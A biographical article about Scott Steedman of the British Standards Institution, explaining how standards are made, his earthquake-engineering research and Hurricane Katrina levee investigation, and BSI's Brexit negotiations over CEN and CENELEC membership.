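# Scott Steedman: from earthquake engineering to Director-General, Standards at BSI

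## What BSI does and what its Director-General, Standards is responsible for

Scott Steedman is a British civil engineer and the Director-General, Standards of the British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes the UK's standards and represents the country in the bodies that write European and international ones. He came to BSI in 2012 from earthquake engineering and consulting, and his time there has included Brexit and the first international standards for artificial intelligence. The post matters because British firms follow these standards when they build, test and manage, and because a standard written with other countries can replace a British one.

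### Standards and the committees that write them

A standard is an agreed document that sets out how to make, test or manage something. It can specify the dimensions of a plug, how to load-test a ladder, or the steps a company should take when a customer complains. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, whereas a regulation is law, and an authority can punish a firm that breaks it. Even when a standard is voluntary, a buyer can refuse goods that don't meet it.

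The government often links standards to regulations through designated standards, which it recognises as a voluntary way to show compliance. For toys, the law sets general safety requirements, and parts of the standard BS EN 71 give the detail, such as how to test for small parts that could choke a child. If a manufacturer follows the designated parts of the standard, the authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirements those parts cover. A manufacturer can choose not to follow them, but must then have an approved body examine the toy.

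BSI's *Working with Governments to Inspire Trust Through Standards* promotes standards to governments as a means of "delivering results without hard regulation". BSI has an interest in that argument because it sells standards. But BSI also agreed with the UK Government, in their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), that slow or outdated standards can hold innovation back, and that standards can create trade barriers as well as remove them.

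Committees of volunteers write the standards. One of them, B512, covers portable ladders. According to HSM's *New chair for BSI ladder committee* (2026), its members include people from the Ladder Association, the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator), Trading Standards and industry bodies. Francis Camilleri, technical director of the company TB Davies, became its chair in September 2026. The people from the trade who help write ladder standards know the product best and have money at stake in the result, which is why the balance of a committee matters so much.

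Work on a new British Standard starts with a proposal. If BSI accepts it, a committee drafts the text, and BSI publishes the draft for public comment, normally for about two months. The committee considers the comments and settles a final version by consensus. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, so sustained objections from consumers or a regulator can block a text, but one stubborn member cannot. The committee reviews the published standard at least every five years and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

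Civil servants also sit on some of these committees. The UK Government and BSI agreed that these officials would indicate how far the government is likely to accept a draft for regulation or purchasing, both before public consultation and at final approval. A committee should therefore know in advance if ministers dislike a standard, though it can still publish it.

According to BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*, 12,643 committee members worked in 1,564 committees that year. BSI published 2,813 standards, put about 2,300 drafts out for public comment and had around 7,000 standards in progress at any one time. Its figures for the whole collection vary. The chief executive's review in the same report gives both "around 40,000" and 45,000, and BSI advertises more than 60,000 British and international standards to governments. The totals presumably count different things.

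BSI also publishes documents that are quicker to produce, such as the Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A sponsor commissions a PAS, which typically takes six to nine months because it does not have to meet the full consultation and consensus requirements. Under the memorandum, BSI must make sure that nobody confuses these documents with formal British Standards.

### National, European and international standards

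BSI is the UK's national standards body, the organisation the country recognises to publish its standards and represent it in international standards bodies. Internationally, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general standards and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes electrical and electronic ones. They jointly publish standards for information technology, including AI. In Europe, CEN covers general standards and CENELEC covers electrotechnical ones. Both are private associations of national bodies, not EU institutions, so countries outside the EU can belong.

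Each country has one member in each of these four organisations, and BSI is the UK's member in all of them. It also represents the UK in ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body that companies can join directly.

ISO has one member per country, so British experts have no personal vote. A BSI committee agrees the UK position, and BSI submits the comments and casts the vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries taking an active part in the work are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Reaching those majorities takes a lot of negotiation. BSI has led the development of ISO 14060, a standard for organisations that want to align with net zero emissions, and hundreds of experts have submitted several thousand comments on it. The draft went out to public consultation in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *ISO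 launches 'world first' Net Zero Aligned Organisations Standard for public consultation* (2026).

National bodies don't have to adopt ISO or IEC standards. BSI can adopt one as a British Standard, with the prefix BS ISO or BS IEC. European standards are much more binding on members. When CEN or CENELEC approves one, every member must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Members also stop their own work on a subject while a European standard on it is being developed. The ladder committee, for example, coordinates the UK's contribution to a CEN committee, and BSI publishes the resulting standard as BS EN 131. Manufacturers get one text for more than thirty countries, but the UK cannot keep a conflicting standard of its own, even if it voted against the European one.

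The information security standard BS 7799 passed through all three levels. In the early 1990s the Department of Trade and Industry worked with a group of companies on a code of practice for protecting information, and BSI published it as BS 7799 in 1995. The code listed sensible measures, such as controlling who can log in to a system and keeping back-up copies. A company could follow its advice, but the code set no firm requirements for an auditor to check.

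BSI supplied those in a second part, published in 1998. It required a company to assess the risks to its information, choose measures to deal with them, record the reasons for its choices and keep the whole arrangement under review. This made the second part a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a product performs. A company that meets such a standard has a methodical way of handling security risks, but its software may still have vulnerabilities.

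ISO and IEC adopted the two parts separately. The code of practice became ISO/IEC 17799 in 2000 and was later renumbered ISO/IEC 27002, and the requirements became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. BSI then published the international text as the British Standard in place of its own. In 2017 CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a European standard, which obliged all their members to publish it. In Britain the document now carries the prefix BS EN ISO/IEC. The UK wrote the first version and gained a worldwide market for its approach, but it gave up control of the text and has a single vote on each revision.

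### The charter, the memorandum and the certification business

BSI began in 1901 as the Engineering Standards Committee, which set out to reduce the variety of steel sections British manufacturers made. It received a Royal Charter in 1929 and took its present name in 1931. A Royal Charter is a grant from the sovereign, on the advice of the Privy Council, that creates a corporation and defines its purposes. BSI describes its charter as "essentially an enabling document", one that sets out what BSI may do and imposes few specific duties.

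BSI is a private company without share capital. It has no investors and reinvests its profits. Under its bye-laws, any person or organisation, of any nationality, can apply to become a subscribing member for an annual fee.

BSI is the national standards body, but that status has no statutory backing, as BSI (2024) acknowledged when it announced its current memorandum with the government. In an earlier memorandum, reprinted in Hansard's *HL Deb 24 November 1982 vol 436 cc964-5WA* (1982), the government recognised BSI as "the national standards authority" and British Standards as agreed technical criteria that serve the public interest. A new memorandum followed in 2002, and Steedman signed its replacement on BSI's behalf on 16 September 2024.

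Under the 2024 memorandum, BSI is the sole producer of British Standards. It must consult the public on every standard, represent UK interests abroad and produce standards that the government needs for legislation. The government agrees to respect BSI's independence and pay an annual grant towards work that the market would not support. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can end it with at least a year's notice.

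Most of BSI's income comes from work other than developing standards, including certification, in which an outside body checks that an organisation or product meets a standard. ISO and IEC do not certify anyone, so a company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate hires a certification body to audit it, and BSI is one of many that compete for this work. BSI also certifies products and processes under its own mark, the Kitemark. For instance, BSI's *GSK First Pharma Company to Certify All Antibiotic Sites to AMR Kitemark* (2026) reports that the drug maker GSK had obtained the Kitemark for antimicrobial resistance at all its antibiotic factories.

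In 2025 the division that develops and sells standards brought in £85.6 million, about 11 per cent of BSI's revenue of £748.9 million. Assurance Services, which certifies management systems and trains people to use them, earned £313.9 million, and Regulatory Services, which tests and certifies products such as medical devices, earned £287.4 million. Consulting made up the remaining £62 million.

BSI has a possible conflict of interest because it publishes standards and also charges for checking against them. It could favour standards that create work for auditors, or word them to suit its own auditors over competitors. Under its charter, BSI may sell certification, testing and consultancy only in a way that does not prejudice its standards work. The memorandum adds what the two parties call a "ring fence". BSI must spend the government grant solely on its work as national standards body,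 must not let commercial interests influence decisions about that work to its detriment, and must ensure that British Standards do not discriminate between certification bodies.

The ring fence allows BSI to use commercial profits to support its standards work. BSI will normally do so if that work makes a loss, though the government accepts that this cannot be a large and permanent subsidy. The certification business therefore helps keep the standards work independent of the Treasury, but it is also the main reason that work needs protection. The charter's safeguard is firmer than the ring fence, which is in a document that neither party can enforce.

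### The Director-General and the chief executive

The fullest definition of Steedman's post is in the memorandum, under a slightly different name. BSI's bye-laws provide for a "Director of Standards", and Steedman used that title when he signed. The UK Government and BSI assign its holder "primary responsibility" for four areas of work:

- managing, coordinating and formulating British Standards and BSI's other standards documents;
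- taking part in European and international standards bodies;
- publishing, promoting and distributing standards;
- the supporting work behind all this, including regular reviews of existing standards and the investigation of concerns about their content.

*British Standards Institution*, a profile from the Commonwealth Enterprise and Investment Council, also lists relations with BSI's counterparts in other countries among Steedman's responsibilities. Much of the job is representation. He sits on the council of ISO and on the boards of IEC and CEN, and in his review of 2025 he described advising ministers and officials across government. In April 2025, for example, BSI and its partners in accreditation and measurement gathered senior civil servants to discuss how standards could help departments reach their policy goals.

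Steedman is responsible for British Standards, but the committees decide what they contain. As Director-General, he is accountable for making sure that the right interests are represented on the committees, the public can comment, old standards are reviewed, and the UK is prepared for negotiations with other countries. A Standards Policy and Strategy Committee, with members from industry, government, academia and consumer bodies, oversees this work. BSI's *Our People* lists Steedman as a member and Debrah Harding as chair since September 2025.

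The chief executive runs BSI, whereas in many public bodies the director-general is in charge. Susan Taylor Martin has been chief executive since January 2021. Under the role description in BSI's *Chief executive officer*, she leads the whole group, develops its corporate plan and answers to the board for its overall performance. Her remit therefore covers both standards and the certification, testing, training and consulting work that brings in nearly nine-tenths of the revenue. The board delegates key operational decisions to her. Steedman sits on the board as an executive director alongside her and the chief financial officer, Paul Quested.

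Responsibility for the standards work is less clearly divided. Knowledge Solutions, the division that develops and sells standards, has its own president, Neil Musk, even though the memorandum makes the Director of Standards primarily responsible for developing and distributing them. In the annual report, the review of Musk's division concentrates on products, programmes and revenue, while Steedman's separate review deals with government, consumers and the international bodies. Most likely, Musk runs the business and Steedman answers to the government, and to BSI's counterparts abroad, for how well BSI performs as the national standards body.

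## Earthquake engineering research and consulting, 1980 to 2011

Steedman worked in engineering for three decades before he joined BSI. He graduated with a first in civil and structural engineering from UMIST, a technical university in Manchester, in 1980. He took an MPhil in soil mechanics at Cambridge in 1981 and a PhD there in 1984, researching how earthquakes affect retaining walls, which hold back soil beside a road, a basement or a quay. He became a lecturer in engineering and a fellow of St Catharine's College in 1983.

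His field, geotechnical earthquake engineering, deals with how the ground behaves in an earthquake and how that affects the structures in it. Much of his research concerned liquefaction. When an earthquake shakes loose, wet sand, the grains pack together faster than the water between them can escape. The water pressure rises until the grains barely press on each other, and the sand flows. He also studied how structures and the surrounding soil push on each other, since an engineer cannot work out how a wall will move without knowing how the soil behind it behaves.

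Steedman visited the sites of two earthquakes in which the ground made the damage much worse. In Mexico City in 1985, the soft clay of an old lake bed amplified the shaking from an earthquake more than 300 km away. In the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 in California, loose fill liquefied under part of San Francisco's waterfront. Engineers who visit after an earthquake can see what failed, but they seldom have measurements from inside the soil, so Steedman used models to obtain them.

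### Centrifuge modelling

A small model on a laboratory bench is a poor guide to how a real wall behaves because the strength and stiffness of soil depend on the pressure it is under. At the foot of a 20 cm model, the weight of the soil above produces only a fiftieth of the pressure at the foot of a 10 m wall. Sand that would compress under the higher pressure may expand under the lower one, so the model can fail in a different way from the wall.

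Centrifuge modelling corrects the pressure by making the soil heavier. The vertical stress at any depth is the soil's density times gravity times the depth, so a model 50 times smaller than the full-size structure has the same stresses when the centrifuge subjects it to 50 times gravity. A 20 cm model then represents a 10 m wall. If the model is 4 m from the axis, the centrifuge must turn at about 106 revolutions a minute to produce 50 times gravity.

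The earthquake's accelerations must also rise 50 times to keep the same proportion to gravity, while its movements shrink 50 times, like the model's dimensions. The acceleration of a vibration is proportional to its movement times the square of its frequency, so the frequency must rise 50 times too. Researchers therefore shake the model at 100 Hz to represent a 2 Hz earthquake, and compress 20 seconds of shaking into 0.4 seconds.

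Water drains from the model 2,500 times faster than from the real ground, because drainage time depends on the square of the distance, but the shaking is only 50 times faster. Plain water would drain too quickly for the model to show liquefaction, so researchers often replace it with a fluid 50 times as viscous. They usually leave the sand grains at their natural size, which matters little for a wall but more for thin layers of soil.

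At Cambridge, Steedman used a centrifuge to test models of walls, dams, levees and foundations under simulated earthquakes. These tests led to his best-known work on retaining walls.

### The Steedman and Zeng method

Engineers had designed retaining walls for earthquakes since the 1920s with the Mononobe-Okabe method, which extends an eighteenth-century calculation by Charles-Augustin de Coulomb. Coulomb pictured a wedge of soil breaking away behind the wall along a flat slip surface. The wedge's weight drives it down the slope, friction along the surface resists it, and the wall must supply the rest of the resistance. Mononobe and Okabe added a constant horizontal force to represent the earthquake. If the design acceleration is 0.2 times gravity, that force is a fifth of the wedge's weight. The method assumes that all the soil in the wedge accelerates together.

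*The influence of phase on the calculation of pseudo-static earth pressure* (Steedman and Zeng, 1990) starts from centrifuge tests that showed the acceleration changing phase on its way up through the soil. An earthquake shakes the base, and the motion travels upwards as a shear wave, which moves the soil sideways. The soil near the surface repeats what the base did a moment earlier.

The method's equation for this appears in Nimbalkar, Choudhury and Mandal (2006), *Seismic stability of reinforced-soil wall by pseudo-dynamic method*. At depth z below the top of the wall and at time t, the horizontal acceleration is:

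a(z, t) = a₀ sin[ω(t − (H − z)/V)]

Here a₀ is the peak acceleration at the base, ω is 2π times the frequency, H is the height of the wall and V is the speed of the shear wave. The term (H − z)/V is the time the wave takes to travel up from the base to depth z. The wave travels more slowly in soft soil, because V is the square root of the ratio of the soil's shear modulus (its stiffness against sideways distortion) to its density.

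For a 10 m wall, a wave travelling at 100 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to get from the base to the surface. At 2 Hz, one cycle of shaking lasts 0.5 seconds, so the surface lags the base by a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees. When acceleration at the base peaks, acceleration at the surface is only 31 per cent of its own peak. The 20 cm model reproduces this lag because the wave crosses it in 2 milliseconds, a fifth of the 10-millisecond cycle at 100 Hz.

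To find the thrust on the wall, the engineer divides the wedge into thin horizontal slices, multiplies the mass of each by its own acceleration and adds up the results. A slice of thickness dz has a mass of (γ/g)(H − z)dz/tan α for each metre of wall, where γ is the weight of a cubic metre of soil, g is gravity and α is the angle of the slip surface to the horizontal. The total horizontal inertia force is:

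Q = [λγk/(4π² tan α)] × [2πH cos ωζ + λ(sin ωζ − sin ωt)]

In this equation k is a₀/g, λ is the wavelength (V divided by the frequency) and ζ is t − H/V. The forces on the wedge must balance, which gives the thrust P. For a smooth vertical wall and dry sand with a friction angle φ, it is:

P = W tan(α − φ) + Q

W is the weight of the wedge. The engineer tries different slip angles and moments in time, and designs for the largest P. Nimbalkar and colleagues show that an infinitely fast wave would make the largest Q equal to kW, the Mononobe-Okabe force, so the older method is a special case of the newer one.

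For the 10 m wall, the largest Q is about 0.96kW, so the lag reduces the earthquake force by only 4 per cent. This agrees with Steedman and Zeng's finding that the phase change has little effect on the total pressure. It has a much greater effect on the distribution of the pressure. Under uniform acceleration, the calculated pressure increases steadily with depth, and the thrust acts a third of the way up the wall. Steedman and Zeng found that it acts higher, which increases the moment tending to overturn the wall, because that moment is the thrust times its height above the base. Raising the same thrust from 3.3 m to 4 m on a 10 m wall would increase the moment by a fifth.

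Steedman and Zeng also found that the greatest earthquake pressure and the peak bending in the wall were roughly in phase with the acceleration at mid-depth, so a designer could keep the simple method by using that acceleration. Their calculations agreed well with the centrifuge tests, but only when they allowed for stronger shaking near the surface than at the base. The acceleration equation gives the same peak at every depth, so that amplification has to come from measurements or a separate assumption.

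The paper has more than 500 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and other engineers have developed its approach as the "pseudo-dynamic method". Nimbalkar and colleagues added vertical waves and applied it to walls in which layers of synthetic material reinforce the soil. For a 5 m wall under a horizontal acceleration of 0.2 times gravity, the reinforcement had to carry 16.8 per cent less force when the shaking period was 0.2 seconds than when it was 0.5 seconds, so timing can matter more than it does in the 10 m example. *Non-limit State Seismic Earth Pressure for Limited Soil Under Rigid Retaining Wall*, by Shan, Dong and colleagues, applies the method to a narrow body of soil behind a wall that rotates about its base.

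The method has serious limits. It treats an earthquake as a regular sine wave, and the basic version gives the soil the same stiffness at every depth, although Steedman and Zeng also considered stiffness that varies. A deeper problem is that the equation includes only waves travelling up and omits their reflection back down from the surface. Nothing above the surface pushes against the soil, so the shear stress there must be zero, and an upward wave alone does not satisfy that condition.

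Bellezza (2014), in *A New Pseudo-dynamic approach for seismic active soil thrust*, critically reviewed the existing method and proposed a new one for soil that absorbs some of the wave's energy. Bellezza (2015), in *Seismic active earth pressure on walls using a new pseudo-dynamic approach*, extended the new method to vertical shaking, using standing waves that meet the surface condition. If the soil in the 10 m example absorbed no energy, a standing wave would shake the surface 3.2 times as hard as the base and in step with it, whereas the original equation gives equal shaking and a lag of 72 degrees. Real soil absorbs energy, which reduces the amplification and restores some of the lag.

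The finding about where the thrust acts does not apply to every wall either. Bellezza, D'Alberto and Fentini, in *Pseudo-dynamic approach for active thrust of submerged soils*, argued that other engineers had wrongly applied an analysis valid for dry soil to soil under water. In their own analysis of fully submerged soil, the thrust acted very close to a third of the way up the wall, as in the older method, so a designer of a quay wall could not simply use the result for dry soil.

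Despite the citations, the main European design standard, Eurocode 8, kept the older Mononobe-Okabe method and would probably continue to use it because it is simple, according to Pereira and Jeanmaire's *Pseudo-static analysis of diaphragm walls* (2020). For walls taller than 10 m, however, the standard let designers average the acceleration over the height if they calculated how the shear wave travels up. This rule accounted for the effect that Steedman and Zeng had described, but did not use their equations. In the paper's example, a quay wall about 20 m high, averaging helped reduce the design acceleration from 0.11 to 0.09 times gravity.

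### Consulting work from 1990

Steedman joined BEQE, an earthquake and risk consultancy, in 1990. In 1993 he moved to the engineering consultancy Sir Alexander Gibb & Partners, where he became Director of Engineering and worked on large infrastructure projects in Britain and abroad. The biography printed with his article *Investigating New Orleans* omits BEQE and gives the second firm's later name, LAWGIBB. In 2000 he joined the structural engineers Whitbybird as Director of Civil Engineering. By 2006 he was working independently on risk, disasters and forensic investigation (finding out why structures have failed).

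He kept up his research interests as a consultant. In 1995 he and Andrew Schofield, the Cambridge professor who had pioneered centrifuge modelling in Britain, brought a large centrifuge into service at the US Army Corps of Engineers' research centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi. A 1998 paper on the seismic design of retaining walls won him an award from the Institution of Civil Engineers. The same year he wrote and presented *How Did They Build That?*, a 13-part television series for the Discovery Channel.

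### The Hurricane Katrina investigation

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005. The Vicksburg centrifuge soon became part of the inquiry into why the city's defences had failed. The US federal government set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Taskforce (IPET), under Ed Link of the University of Maryland, to establish the facts. The Army Corps of Engineers led the investigation even though it was responsible for the defences.

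With Michael Sharp of the Corps' research centre, Steedman co-led the study of the levees, the earth banks that keep water out of the city. Steedman described the work in *Ingenia*, the engineering magazine he then edited. The storm had damaged 169 of the 284 miles of federal levees and floodwalls and 34 of the 71 major pumping stations. It had also destroyed almost all the wind and wave gauges, so the teams had to rely on witness statements, high-water marks and surveys.

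IPET counted 50 breaches. At 46 of them, water poured over the top and eroded the landward side until the levee gave way. The other four happened before the water reached the top: one on the 17th Street Canal, two on the London Avenue Canal, and one on the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal. These were harder to explain, because a wall should not fail when the water is below the level it was designed for.

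All four had a floodwall running through an old levee, which let engineers raise the defences without taking more land to widen the bank. The levees sat on a soft mixture of peat and clay, with soft clay beneath it at the 17th Street breach and sand at both London Avenue breaches. IPET used computer models and slope calculations to look for the cause, and tested its explanation with centrifuge models at Vicksburg and at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State.

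*New Orleans Levee System Performance during Hurricane Katrina* (2008), by Sasanakul, Vanadit-Ellis and colleagues including Steedman, reported the 17th Street tests. When the water in the model canal rose above the top of the earth bank and pressed on the floodwall, a crack opened in front of it and filled with water. The landward part of the levee then slid sideways on the clay, along a surface that started at the foot of the wall.

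The crack let water press on the buried part of the wall as well, and the soil on the canal side no longer helped to resist the load. In a crack 5 m deep, the water pushes on each metre of the wall's length with a force of about 123 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 12.5 tonnes. Steedman described the crack as effectively cutting the levee in half, and wrote that it had not been considered in the original design.

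The London Avenue levees failed differently after a similar gap had formed. Ubilla, Abdoun and colleagues (2008), again including Steedman, reported those tests in a companion paper. They found that the gap weakened the foundation on the protected side by letting canal water run down into the sand, where it raised the pressure under the landward half of the levee. That pressure carried part of the levee's weight, so the sand grains pressed less firmly on each other and resisted sliding less.

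The teams built these models after the hurricane, so they already knew which levees had failed. The tests would have proved little if every model had collapsed, so the teams also modelled two sections of the Orleans Canal that had survived. According to Sasanakul and colleagues, the northern section showed that the tests could reproduce survival as well as failure. The results also depended on the shape of the levee, the depth of the wall and the layers of soil beneath it, so a gap was dangerous only in some places.

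An independent team also considered the gap critical but put more weight on the soil. In *New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina. III*, Seed, Bea and colleagues attributed the 17th Street failure partly to a thin layer of sensitive clay, laid down by an earlier hurricane, which loses much of its strength when disturbed. They also stressed the need for correct estimates of soil strength at and beyond the levee's landward edge. A centrifuge model could easily miss such a thin clay layer, since 3 cm of clay in the ground would be 0.6 mm thick at one-fiftieth scale. The tests are better evidence for the gap than for the exact surface on which the levee slid.

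EMC Consultants' *Peer Review Report London Avenue Canal I-wall Load Test* (2007) cited IPET's conclusion that a gap could form and give water an easy path down the wall. In August 2007 the Corps followed up this finding with a full-scale test, loading a 150-foot section of the surviving London Avenue floodwall with water. The engineering firm URS (2007) ran the instruments that recorded how the wall and levee behaved.

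Steedman reported that large parts of the system were lower than anyone had thought, which contributed to the disaster along with poor foundations and overtopping. The city's soft clay had sunk and taken many of the official survey markers with it. Some designers had also used out-of-date heights for the markers, so a builder could follow the drawings exactly and still produce a wall that was too low. IPET called the defences "a system in name only", but also found that Katrina would have caused widespread flooding even if the levees had held.

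IPET, which the Corps led, found that the designs of the Corps' own floodwalls on the three canals were inadequate. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, quoted this finding. The US government gave Steedman its Outstanding Civilian Service Medal in 2007 for his part in the work. He and Sharp published a further analysis of the model tests in 2011, which won the Institution of Civil Engineers' Crampton Prize in 2012.

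## The Royal Academy of Engineering, BSI, CEN and ISO, 1997 to 2021

From 1997 Steedman combined consulting with part-time posts in professional bodies. The first was the presidency of the European Council for Construction Research, Development and Innovation (ECCREDI), which he held until 2008. ECCREDI brings together European associations of contractors, designers, manufacturers and research institutes, and makes the case for construction research to the European Commission. It cannot instruct its members, so Steedman had to find positions they would all accept. He needed the same skill later at BSI, because standards depend on consensus.

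The Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national academy for the profession, elected Steedman a fellow in 2001. Fellows choose new fellows for their achievements, and the Academy draws on their expertise when it advises the government. He was one of its vice-presidents from 2003 to 2009, which gave him a seat on its council. From 2004 to 2021, including his first nine years at BSI, he was also editor-in-chief of the Academy's magazine, *Ingenia*, which explains engineering topics to readers who don't specialise in them.

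The Institution of Civil Engineers also made him a fellow in 2001, and he was a vice-president from 2005 to 2009. New Food's *Dr Scott Steedman* and OpenUK's *Dr Scott Steedman* both call him a former vice-president. Holyrood's *Dr Scott Steedman*, a speaker profile for an event, calls him a past president, which is almost certainly wrong, since a biography would hardly leave out the Institution's highest office.

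He was a director of the Institution's commercial subsidiary, Thomas Telford Ltd, from 1999 to 2009, and chaired it from 2003 to 2007. Thomas Telford published the journal *Géotechnique*, where his 1990 paper with Zeng had appeared. The company sold technical documents on behalf of a chartered body, much as BSI does on a larger scale.

In 2007, the Foundation for Science and Technology gave him its Lord Lloyd of Kilgerran Award for applying science and technology to benefit society. He also received his American medal for the Katrina investigation that year. He became a CBE in 2010 for services to engineering. From 2009 to 2015 he was a non-executive board member of the Port of London Authority, which manages navigation on the tidal Thames.

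### Director of Standards at BSI

Steedman joined BSI in January 2012 as Director of Standards, and BSI appointed him to its board that October. The move had some continuity with his consulting career. *Scott Steedman*, a trade profile from his years in that post, lists organisational change and innovation strategy among his specialisms, alongside earthquakes and forensic engineering.

The job carried public duties, but BSI reported that government funding made up only about 6 per cent of its standards revenue in 2013–14, so most of the rest had to come from customers. Steedman told peers in 2017 that about 95 per cent of the standards BSI adopted were international or European. "Really, we hardly make British standards any more," he said, in evidence printed in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Brexit* (2017). To influence the standards British firms used, a Director of Standards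 therefore had to work largely through ISO, IEC and the European bodies.

### Vice-president for policy at CEN and ISO

CEN has a president and three vice-presidents, one each for policy, finance and technical work. Steedman was vice-president for policy, a post that covers CEN's direction and its relations with outside bodies. BSI gives his term as 2013 to 2017, while another published biography gives 2012 to 2016. The difference may be between the date of his election and the date he took office. By January 2017 he had started the equivalent job at ISO.

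EU Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation took effect on 1 January 2013. It set the terms on which the Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC for standards to support EU law, and required the two bodies to encourage small firms and consumer groups to take part. A progress report by DIN, the German standards body, describes the action plans that CEN, CENELEC and their members drew up in response. CEN and CENELEC also set joint ambitions for 2020 and promised to measure progress towards them. These were collective decisions, and Steedman's share is hard to separate from that of the other officers.

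His duties at ISO are much clearer. Under ISO's *Rules of Procedure* (2019), the vice-president for policy chaired three groups:

- a strategy and policy committee of seven to ten Council members, which drafted ISO's strategy, checked progress and recommended new areas for standards;
- an oversight committee, which reviewed how ISO was run and had to ensure a proper investigation of any allegation of fraud or abuse of authority;
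- an advisory group on ISO's information technology.

The vice-president could speak in the Council but not vote. Twenty national bodies made its decisions. Six, including BSI, had permanent seats, and ISO's members elected the other 14. Steedman therefore influenced decisions by preparing proposals and persuading the Council to accept them.

The largest piece of work in Steedman's term was ISO Strategy 2030, which his committee had the task of drafting. ISO records that Javier García, a Council member from 2018 to 2021, helped design the strategy and plan how to carry it out. One of its priorities is to demonstrate the benefits of standards, a cause Steedman had already taken up in February 2019 at a meeting of ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

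According to the minutes (World Standards Cooperation, 2019), he argued that nobody had yet developed measures of the value of standards. He wanted an international research programme to study, as well as trade, social and environmental effects, which are harder to measure. The meeting agreed only to consider setting up a task group.

Some national estimates already existed. In the British Safety Council's *Ensuring consistent standards*, BSI put the contribution of standards to the UK economy at £8.2 billion in 2013, or 28.4 per cent of annual GDP growth. But estimates of growth do not count the accidents that safety standards prevent, so they miss much of what Steedman wanted to measure.

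ISO's members re-elected Steedman during his term. In *Maintaining the status of British Standards*, Steedman (2019) also listed BSI-led work to reduce duplication between ISO, IEC and the ITU, which can otherwise write competing standards on the same subject. ISO's *Annual report 2018* describes a closer partnership with IEC. In September 2021, near the end of his term, BSI hosted the annual meeting at which ISO adopted the London Declaration, a commitment to consider climate science in new and revised standards.

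### Brexit and the membership rules

Brexit threatened BSI's place in CEN and CENELEC even though neither is an EU body. Their statutes required each member to come from a country that was in the EU, in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) or seeking to join the EU. In 2017 all 34 member countries, including Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, fit one of these categories. The UK would fit none of them once it left the EU.

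On 11 July 2017 Steedman told the Lords' EU Justice Sub-Committee that if BSI lost its membership, he expected British firms to keep using European standards to reach the EU market. BSI would most likely adopt the standards anyway because that would be simplest, but British experts and consumers would have no say in what they contained.

According to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction's summary of a BBC report on the hearing, Steedman said that firms would use European standards "because they have to". In the corrected transcript, he said firms would use them because they offered the easiest route into the EU market. The transcript is the better description, since the standards are voluntary.

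One peer asked why membership was being discussed at all if the bodies were private and already had members outside the EU. Steedman replied that the people who wrote the statutes had not imagined a country in the UK's position. The European Commission also had an interest in the outcome. It helped to fund CEN and CENELEC, asked them for standards to support EU law, and gave the European standards bodies the exclusive right to use the "EN" label.

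BSI, not the government, was responsible for getting the statutes changed, and Steedman said he was already negotiating. The amendment might be only a few words long, but a good number of members had to approve it, and some might refuse for political reasons. He also worried that if the UK left before the new text was ready, other members could question whether British experts still had a right to take part. The wording was difficult too, because a clause that let the UK stay might also let in distant countries that the existing members did not want.

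Steedman was still optimistic, mainly because of his talks with the larger members. They wanted a general commitment that the UK would keep its existing market structure, in which voluntary standards support regulation. He also thought the UK had a lot to offer. BSI ran the secretariats for most of the world's main business standards, including those on quality management and bribery.

He was less happy with the attention he got from ministers, who rarely asked BSI how standards worked with regulation. He feared that the government could "sleepwalk into problems" in its enthusiasm for trade deals. If it abandoned the market structure that the other members cared about, it would undermine his negotiation.

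Leon Livermore, chief executive of the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, supported continued membership, which would protect the UK's right to send experts to committees. But he warned that fewer trading standards staff could volunteer, because their numbers had fallen by 60 per cent in six or seven years, according to his profession's workforce survey.

The committee published its report that December. Its main conclusion, according to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Government unable to protect consumer rights states House of Lords Brexit Report* (2017), was that the government could not ensure the protection of UK consumer rights after Brexit. In the Lords debate on the report, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Brexit*, the first update one speaker requested from the minister was on membership of CEN and CENELEC.

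### From the transition plan to the vote of November 2021

On 23 November 2018 the general assemblies of CEN and CENELEC approved a transition plan that temporarily closed the gap Steedman had feared. According to DIN's *Future role of BSI in CEN and CENELEC*, BSI would keep all its rights and obligations from the day the UK left the EU until 31 December 2020, with or without a withdrawal agreement. A neutral outside party would review whether BSI still met the membership criteria. The assemblies would then decide in November 2020 on BSI's future status and on any changes to their rules.

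By May 2019 a working group of the two bodies had begun reviewing the principles of membership. Steedman reported that more than 30 organisations had signed a letter to the Secretary of State supporting BSI's full membership. He called the business department's endorsement of BSI's independence "crucial", presumably because the other members needed to know that BSI could meet its obligations whatever ministers wanted. The government had also prepared legislation for a no-deal Brexit that effectively copied the European way of using standards in regulation. This was close to the commitment the larger members had asked for in 2017.

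BSI's certification business risked losing its power after Brexit to approve products for the CE mark, which many goods must carry to be sold in the EU. BSI therefore set up an approval body in the Netherlands, and it obtained Dutch accreditation in December 2018. BSI could not move its standards work abroad because a national standards body represents its own country.

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. Three days later, the government said in a written answer that it supported the steps BSI was taking and stressed that BSI was independent of government (Parallel Parliament, *European Committee for Standardization*, 2020).

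The permanent settlement took about a year longer than planned. In June 2021 the general assemblies agreed by a large majority to revise the statutes, according to *BSI Membership of CEN and CENELEC* (2021) by BEAMA, a trade association for electrical manufacturers. The revision created a new category of full membership, and BSI had to pass an assessment over the summer to qualify. On 25 November 2021 the assemblies confirmed BSI's membership, which took effect on 1 January 2022.

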